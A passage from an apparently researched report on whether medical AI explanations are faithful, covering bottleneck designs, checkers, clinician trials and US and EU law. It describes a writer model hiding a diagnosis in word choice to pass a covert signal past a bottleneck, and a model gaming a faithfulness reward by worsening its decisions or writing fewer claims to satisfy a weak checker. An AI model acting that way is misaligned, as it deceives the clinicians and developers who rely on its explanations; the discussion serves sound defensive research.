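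The scan can then affect the answer only through those words. If a radiologist deletes "spiculated", the answering model can't recover that detail because it doesn't receive the scan. The model may still ignore the explanation, as LLaVA-Med usually did in Bhowal and Mahanta's test with a blank image. A developer should therefore also run the answering model without an explanation and check how often the answer stays the same.

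The wording can also carry a hidden signal. A writer model that has already reached a diagnosis could use "marked spiculation" for cancer and "prominent spiculation" for a harmless nodule. A radiologist would read these as the same finding, but the choice between them is enough to convey a yes-or-no answer. Ten such choices can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 messages. The risk is greatest when developers train the two models together and reward correct answers, which is how SELOR's two parts could have developed such a code.

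Having a third model paraphrase the explanation before the answering model reads it should remove most signals of this kind. It would not remove a signal carried by which findings the explanation mentions. If scanner grain leads the explaining model to mention one patient's spikes and another's youth, both statements are true and any paraphrase would keep them.

Closing the direct route also means that the decision can't use anything the writer omits. Vera Zúñiga's experiment gives a rough idea of how much this reduces accuracy, because his program receives only the extracted findings. On 559 deliberately messy notes, it chose the right category 98.6% of the time with findings from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 99.5% with findings from a small local model. The larger Claude Opus 5.5, working directly from the notes, reached 99.8%. These losses are small, but his six scores specify in advance which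 findings matter. On an open diagnostic question, the writer has to select the findings without that guidance, so the loss could be much larger.

### Named findings inside a language model

A concept bottleneck can take text as well as images. A language model converts a clinical note into vectors, a layer converts those into scores for named findings, and the decision depends only on the scores. Moreau and colleagues' f-CBM applied this design to news articles. As with images, the design guarantees that the decision is made from the scores, but leakage can still change what the scores mean.

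Generating text through such a layer is harder. Scores for twenty clinical findings cannot determine whether the next word should be "the" or "her", so the model also needs unnamed features. Those features can carry information about the diagnosis as well as the grammar, allowing it to bypass the named findings.

K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*, use named pieces of text instead of concept scores. Their model, CALM, reads each section of a note separately and turns it into a contribution:

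score = *b* + (1/*M*) Σ ℓᵢ(*x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the text of one of *M* sections, ℓᵢ is that section's contribution and *b* is a constant. This is an additive model whose terms take text instead of numbers. By construction, the contribution of "Physical exam" depends only on the text under that heading.

K and colleagues predicted death among intensive care patients, using either eight sections of the admission note or 50 questions and answers that another language model had written from the note. The table shows their largest model's area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that suits rare outcomes. Random guessing would score about 0.10 here.

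| Input | Model reads everything together | CALM |
|---|---|---|
| Eight sections of the note | 0.532 | 0.496 |
| 50 questions and answers | 0.467 | 0.451 |

Rewriting the note as 50 answers reduced performance by 0.065, and adding up separate contributions reduced it by a further 0.016. The model that gives the finer explanation is therefore considerably less accurate than one that reads the whole note. On a third dataset, of long discharge notes, CALM did about as well as the ordinary models.

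It is still unclear what CALM responded to within each piece. It assigned different risks to "Room air" and "Room air (RA)", which mean the same thing. In the version with eight sections, "Allergies" was one of the two most influential. Allergies seem unlikely to explain so many deaths, so the model may have responded to something else in that section, but the size of the contribution does not show what.

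### Rewarding explanations that match behaviour

Developers can also keep an ordinary language model and change its training. The model gives an answer and an explanation, a program alters a finding that the explanation cites, and the model answers again. Training rewards the model if its answer changes as the explanation implies. WeNLEX's training applies a related idea to chest X-rays.

Training raises the share of explanations that pass the chosen test, on cases like those used in training, but it guarantees nothing about any single explanation. Its value also depends on the test, since a model that passes one test may still fail another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* suggests that no single evaluation metric is enough for every task and application.

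A badly chosen reward could even make the model's decisions worse. Suppose a nodule is both spiculated and growing, and either finding is enough to make it suspicious. A sound model still answers "suspicious" after the program deletes the spiculation, so it earns nothing from a reward for changed answers. It could earn the reward by ignoring the growth and switching to "not suspicious". Its explanation would then match its behaviour, but only because its decisions had become worse. Also rewarding correct answers on the altered cases would discourage this, but someone would have to know the correct answer for each one.

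### Putting calculated contributions into words

In another common arrangement, a prediction model makes the decision, a separate method calculates how much each input contributed, and a language model writes a report from those figures. The language model cannot affect the prediction, but its report can misstate the figures, and the figures can misrepresent the prediction model.

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) tested this arrangement on patients with mild cognitive impairment. The model predicts whether a patient will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. It uses demographics, cognitive tests, MRI, amyloid PET (a scan for protein deposits in the brain), spinal fluid and a genetic test. Kamalov took 307 people with all six, hid every combination of the last four, and had the system predict and explain from what remained.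 Kamalov then restored the hidden results and observed how the prediction changed.

Each contribution is a Shapley value, the average change in the prediction when one kind of data is added, taken over every possible order of adding the different kinds. By construction, the contributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and a reference prediction. But a missing scan can also receive a contribution, because the program still has to handle the gap in some way. Suppose cognitive tests contribute +0.20, MRI +0.08, demographics −0.02 and a PET scan that never took place +0.10. Ignoring signs, the missing scan accounts for 0.10 of the total 0.40, or 25%.

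Kamalov calls this phantom attribution. It averaged 12% to 23% across five ways of handling missing data and reached 28% to 45% when all four tests were missing. Some of it may be legitimate, since the absence of a test can be informative. The figure also depends on the reference. When Kamalov filled gaps with average values, phantom attribution for the same model was zero with the average patient as the reference and 18% with a sample of patients.

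Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then wrote 51,200 reports under four sets of instructions. The strictest set added a program that checked each claim it could identify and sent the wrong ones back to the model for up to three rounds of revision. A direction claim is a statement such as "the MRI raises this patient's risk".

| Instructions | Missing tests acknowledged (open models) | Direction claims correct (open models) | Claims about ordering a missing test correct (open models) | Same claims, Sonnet 5.5 |
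|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions only | 48% | 87% | 39% | 17% |
| Missing tests named | 88% | 88% | 27% | 6% |
| Fixed template | 85% | 86% | 41% | 82% |
| Template and checking | 84% | 88% | 69% | 99.9% |

Naming the missing tests made the open models much better at reporting that they were missing and cut the share of claims that cited a missing test as evidence from 2.1% to 0.1%. However, it sometimes led the smaller models to report a completed test as missing. The template, which has a field where the model can write "none", eliminated that error.

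Phantom attribution also affected the reports. Kamalov finds that a rise in its share of the total from 0% to 100% doubled the odds of a claim citing a missing test as evidence. A rise of ten percentage points would increase the odds by about 7%.

### What the checker missed

Checking did not make the open models' claims about direction more accurate, because the checker missed nearly all of them. In a sample of reports, it detected 120 claims about direction or ranking, while a language model used as a judge found 8,615 about direction alone. A physician confirmed that 27 of 50 other reports contained a wrong direction or a misstated fact about the patient. The checker had flagged none of those 27, and by its own measure the revised reports were almost perfectly faithful.

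The revised reports contained fewer errors, mainly because they made fewer direction claims, 5.6 on average instead of 8.8. A developer who used this checker as a training reward might likewise get a model that writes less, with the same proportion of mistakes. Larger models made fewer mistakes whatever instructions they were given, and the judge found only two wrong directions among 4,228 claims by Sonnet 5.5. That judge has had limited validation, since Kamalov compared it with physician-confirmed annotations on only 24 reports, and one of the two language models that served as judges had drafted those annotations.

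### Whether another test would change the prediction

The checker was much better at claims about missing tests, such as "an amyloid scan is unlikely to change this assessment". It restored the scan, ran the prediction model again and rejected the claim if the risk moved by at least 10 percentage points. Across all four sets of instructions, 71% of the open models' claims about missing tests were that the test would change the assessment, but it did so in only 26% of cases. With checking, the open models were right 69% of the time, less than the roughly 74% they would have reached by always answering "no".

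Sonnet 5.5 reached 99.9% with a checker that had access to the hidden result and could signal when the model's claim was wrong. This check can't be run for a patient who has never had the scan, because there is no result to restore. Kamalov suggests running the prediction model on hypothetical values instead. A program could try 100 plausible scan results and report, for example, that the predicted risk changed by at least 10 points in 26 of them. The language model would then only have to state a calculated figure, but that figure would depend on which results were included as plausible for that patient.

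## How explanations affect clinicians and what regulators require

A doctor can read a faithful explanation of a model's answer and still make the wrong decision. The explanation is valuable to her mainly if it helps her accept correct advice from the model and reject incorrect advice. Researchers can find out whether explanations do this only by testing them with clinicians. The results so far are mixed, and the law requires less than one might expect.

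### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Suppose a model is right about 80 nodules in 100. Without explanations, a radiologist follows 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Assume she is right whenever she follows a right answer or rejects a wrong one, and wrong otherwise. She then gets 64 + 12 = 76 nodules right. Now the model adds a persuasive explanation to every answer, and she follows 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Her total rises to 72 + 10 = 82, although the explanations have only made her more likely to follow the model. If the model were right about only 40 nodules in 100, perhaps because of a new scanner, the same explanations would lower her total from 68 to 66.

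A useful study therefore reports results for correct and incorrect advice separately. Some studies cannot do this. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave participants only correct advice, so it could not test whether explanations help people catch wrong advice.

Wrong AI advice can strongly influence radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were meant to build trust, so the effect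 may be smaller in ordinary practice.

### Highlighted regions and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. Starting in 2022, they randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read cases of acute respiratory failure with a chest X-ray and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI. Six others came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations of these predictions based on the image.

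Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is therefore possible, though even 7.2 points would not have offset the harm.

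The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians could see this evidence of the fault on the screen but mostly did not benefit from it. One possible reason is that, as Rudin says of heat maps, a bright patch over a bone doesn't show how the model interpreted it. The participants were also hospital generalists, and radiologists might have noticed more.

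Heat maps may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The difference the heat map made was not statistically significant. The review judged only eight (15.7%) of the studies it assessed to have a low risk of bias.

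### Written explanations are the most popular and the most misleading

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with heat maps. Each of 85 doctors and medical students, most of them not specialist radiologists, judged 80 chest X-rays: 20 with the model's suggested finding alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers chose the cases so that the suggestion was right 70% of the time. The written explanations came from a generator like those in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, which write only after the model has chosen the finding.

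Overall, the four conditions did not differ significantly. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only the text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw both kinds of explanation, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the heat map. As in the nodule example above, the text made participants more likely to agree with the model. Those who saw only the text agreed with it 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

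Three radiologists had also rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, which the researchers point out is different from faithfulness. When the model's suggestion was wrong, well-rated text was harmful, making participants 10.1 points more likely to agree with the model than if they had no explanation. When the suggestion was right, participants did 6.6 points better with poorly rated text than with a heat map, apparently because they went along with the text despite its mistakes.

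The best results came from showing text and heat map together when good explanations accompanied correct suggestions and poor explanations accompanied wrong ones. In those cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. A hospital cannot arrange this pairing, because it would have to know in advance which suggestions were wrong. The result still supports faithful explanations, because if a model misread an image, a faithful explanation would show the misreading, and that kind of poor explanation helps a doctor catch the error.

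On average, participants ranked the model with text explanations first and the one with heat maps last. They thought the heat-map model was 17% less accurate than the text model, although both had the same accuracy by design. Participants also took longer with text explanations, at 42.8 seconds per X-ray compared with 36.0 with no explanation.

### Confidence, trust and workload

Many systems display a confidence score as a simpler kind of explanation. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 American clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They read ten images without the model's help. In four more stages of ten images each, they saw the model's answer, then probabilities as well, then the suspected location of the tumour, and finally a location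 map marking areas of high and low confidence. The model was right 81% of the time.

The added detail did not significantly change how mentally demanding the clinicians found the task. Stress rose by 0.39 on a five-point scale when the location first appeared (p = 0.015) and by a smaller, non-significant amount in the other two stages. But everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the study cannot separate the display's effect from practice or fatigue.

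When the model's confidence was below 90%, clinicians sensibly trusted it slightly less, by 0.16 points, and took longer over their diagnosis. The abstract also says that high confidence substantially increased trust and led to overreliance, but the results support this poorly. Trust rose by only 0.10 points, which was not significant (p = 0.169). The paper bases its claim of overreliance on a fall in accuracy of 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.020), but it reports a larger fall of 8.7 percentage points for low confidence with a p-value of 0.675. These figures imply standard errors that differ by a factor of about thirty within one analysis, so one of the figures may be a misprint. Even if the figures are correct, the study does not establish overreliance, because it did not report separately how often clinicians accepted right and wrong answers.

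In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians use a model that recommends fluids and blood pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in their decisions and raised their opinion of the model, but did not appear to change how often they followed its recommendations. Some clinicians ignored the model throughout and others relied on it in every decision, but many adopted one part of a recommendation and adjusted or postponed another. Nobody knows the right treatment for most of these patients, so the study could not measure whether changing the recommendations in this way improved their care.

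### Radiologists who read a language model's reasoning

The most favourable evidence for written reasoning comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomised 101 American radiologists to four groups of 23 to 30, and each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or two images. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw a different kind of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

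Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors recognise and correct the model's errors. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. In cells with two figures, the first is for cases with a correct explanation and the second is for cases with an incorrect one. For the list, the table counts only the first diagnosis.

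| Format | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 90.1%, 81.2% | 25.0%, 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7%, 75.0% | 63.3%, 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8%, 94.0% | 30.4% |

The reasoning worked much better than the list, which evidently made radiologists reluctant to consider anything not on it. But they were no better at rejecting wrong answers with the reasoning than with a bare diagnosis. They followed 30.4% of the wrong answers that came with reasoning, and 25.0% or 30.6% of those that came without it.

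Much of the 7.2-point advantage may have come from better diagnoses rather than from showing the reasoning. Asking GPT-4 to reason raised the share of its diagnoses that were correct from 75% to 80%, so the groups did not receive equally good advice. When the researchers kept only cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and they found no significant effect of reasoning. They note that this restriction removes cases where the advice made the most difference. A fairer test would give every group the same diagnoses and vary only the accompanying text.

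### Citations that physicians can check

A language model can also cite sources for its answer instead of describing how it reached that answer. A doctor can then check the answer against a guideline without knowing how the model works. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

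Accuracy rose from 70.8% (67.0 to 74.5) to 82.6% (80.0 to 85.2). The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Everyone saw the citations, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the citations from that of the answer. But it shows how physicians behaved when they thought at least one source supported the model and when they did not.

| Situation | At least one source seen as supportive | No source seen as supportive |
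|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians had good reason to give weight to the sources, because the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters judged that the sources supported its answer and on 65.8% of the others. The bottom row shows the danger, as physicians gave up 15 of 23 right answers after judging that a source supported the wrong one.

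The researchers did not randomise which answers had convincing sources, and the numbers in that row are small. A physician who already found the model's answer persuasive may have been more likely to read a source as supporting it. In that case, her judgment of the source would partly be a result of changing her mind rather than the cause. Either way, the physicians in those 15 cases had looked at the evidence and still gave up the right answer.

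Doctors working with a model do not always make better decisions than the model alone. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but were not clearly better than the AI alone. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

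### An interpretable model in clinicians' hands

There is much less evidence on inherently interpretable models. The best-known experiment is reported in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns* (2024), for which Barnett, Guo and colleagues built a prototype network for the kind of EEG that 2HELPS2B scores. The network classifies a 50-second recording as seizure, one of four other potentially harmful patterns, or "other", and displays similar past recordings. Eight medical professionals classified 100 recordings with and without it. Their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight improved.

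This is a large gain, but the study compared an interpretable model with no model. A black box that gave the same answers without the past recordings might have helped just as much. The average gain also combines cases where the model's advice was right with cases where it was wrong. The network was more accurate than a comparable black box, which supports Rudin's view that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, but this does not show how the displayed recordings affected the readers.

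No published experiment seems to have randomised clinicians between an inherently interpretable model and a self-explaining one of equal accuracy. The experiments above measure how various kinds of explanation affect clinicians, but they do not vary faithfulness itself, for instance by giving one group the real reasons for each answer and another group equally plausible false ones. So we cannot yet tell how much of the harm from written explanations would disappear if they were faithful to the model.

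### The case for validation over explanation

Some writers argue that medicine should care more about whether a model works than why. London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) points out that medicine already treats drugs this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors relied on evidence that the drugs worked. Theories about mechanisms have often been incomplete or wrong. London therefore wants regulators to concentrate on whether a system is accurate and reliable for a specified task.

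Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, because they think current methods cannot explain individual decisions. They share Rudin's objection to heat maps and add that people tend to assume the model responded to whatever they would have found important. They recommend thorough testing on several populations instead, and think explanations are mainly useful for helping developers and auditors find faults.

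The experiments give this position considerable support. Jabbour and colleagues' explanations did not undo the biased model's effect, but a separate accuracy test on patients over 80 could have exposed the bias before anyone used the model. The criticism of heat maps applies less to a points card, where the clinician sees the actual calculation.

The comparison with drugs has limits, however. Validation covers only the patients and conditions tested, and a hospital can change its scanner at any time. A model can also score well in validation after learning the wrong thing, as the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective would have. Doctors caught that problem in a meeting, where they had time to discuss a rule that applied to every patient. Judging one prediction during a shift is a different task, so explanations may be better at helping experts find errors in a model than at helping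 a busy doctor find errors in its output.

Explanations also let people contest a decision. If a program misses a risk factor and makes a patient's HEART score too low, a list of the findings behind the score shows her and her doctor which entry to correct. Knowing only that the program is right 87% of the time would give them nothing to dispute. The list has to be faithful for this to work, because correcting an entry that had not affected the score would not change it.

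Another reply, from Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*, is that a model benefits patients only through what doctors and patients make of its output, so a slightly less accurate but interpretable model may do more good. Hatherley (2023) adds in *Data over dialogue* that medical AI may damage understanding and communication between clinicians and patients, and that greater accuracy alone would not prevent this. These hypotheses are reasonable, but the experiments above offer little evidence that explanations help doctors use a model better.

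### The United States: reviewing the basis of a recommendation

US law does not require medical AI in general to explain its individual outputs. Explanation matters mainly for deciding whether a program counts as a medical device. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software for health professionals from device regulation. One condition is that the software lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

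The exemption does not cover software that analyses a medical image or a signal such as an EEG. A neural network that analyses lung nodules on scans is therefore a device whether or not it is interpretable, and its maker has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. A program that applies the HEART score to typed-in findings could qualify for the exemption if it met the other conditions, and so could a language model that reads clinical notes and recommends a treatment.

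The FDA's guidance on decision-support software, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the condition. It recommends that developers state the software's intended use and intended patients. They should also describe in plain language its logic or methods, the data behind the algorithm and the results of validation. The output should alert the professional to relevant facts about the patient and to gaps such as missing data. Software for urgent decisions has difficulty meeting the condition because the professional may not have time to review anything.

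The statute's wording could be read as requiring faithfulness, since an invented reason is not the basis of a recommendation. But under the guidance, the doctor should be able to reach her own judgment from the patient's facts and the medical evidence, and there is no test of whether the stated reasons produced the answer. A language model that cites a relevant guideline might therefore satisfy the guidance even if the guideline had no effect on its answer. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that this protection is limited, because their physicians could review the sources and sometimes gave up right answers after doing so.

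### The EU AI Act: interpretable output and a limited right to an explanation

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to make them transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Developers must also supply complete, correct and clear instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

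Those two words allow for systems that do not explain individual outputs. The Article does not require that a person be able to read the model, and it sets no standard of faithfulness for explanations. The requirement for correct instructions gives a hospital some protection. For example, a developer's manual would be wrong if it said that a nodule network's written findings were the reasons for its score when a separate branch produced them. Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which is the problem that Kayser and colleagues measured.

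Under the EU AI Act, medical devices containing AI generally count as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Article 13 will now apply to these devices from 2 August 2028 and to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027.

Article 86 gives individuals the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An explanation that misstated the system's part would not meet these terms, so the Article requires some truthfulness about the system's role in the procedure. But a hospital could truthfully say that a score of 5 had moved a patient up the waiting list without being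 able to say why the network gave her that score.

The right also covers less of medicine than its wording suggests, because it applies only to systems listed in Annex III. These include systems for emergency patient triage, eligibility for public healthcare services, and health insurance pricing, but not ordinary diagnostic devices. If a nodule network missed a patient's cancer, the patient could not use Article 86 to find out why. The Article falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, but it depends on classification rules that begin in December 2027, so people will probably find it hard to use before then.

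### The Court of Justice: the procedure actually applied

The clearest requirement for a faithful explanation comes from data protection law. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice decided case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The General Data Protection Regulation entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had not given her enough.

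The Court held that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data, so that she could understand which data the assessment used and how. It must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

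The ruling thus requires both qualities that Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished, or at least an explanation that is faithful and that its reader can follow. A text generator that produced convincing reasons unrelated to the score would not meet this requirement, and a readable model with 4,456 terms might not meet it either if the hospital simply printed them all.

How far the ruling applies in medicine depends on the doctor's role in the decision. The right applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It probably doesn't apply when a radiologist reads the scan herself and treats the model's score as one piece of evidence. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, however, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. The right might therefore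 apply in a hospital where staff almost always followed a triage score, and experiments like Dratsch and colleagues' suggest that staff may follow such advice more closely than they realise.

The Court also suggested that an explanation could tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. A hospital can calculate this directly from a points card such as 2HELPS2B. With a black box, the hospital can change an entry, rerun the model and report the new result, which will be true of the model even though nobody can read its workings. A language model can write such an explanation without testing the changed data, so the hospital would have to rerun the case with that data before relying on the explanation as an account of the procedure actually applied.
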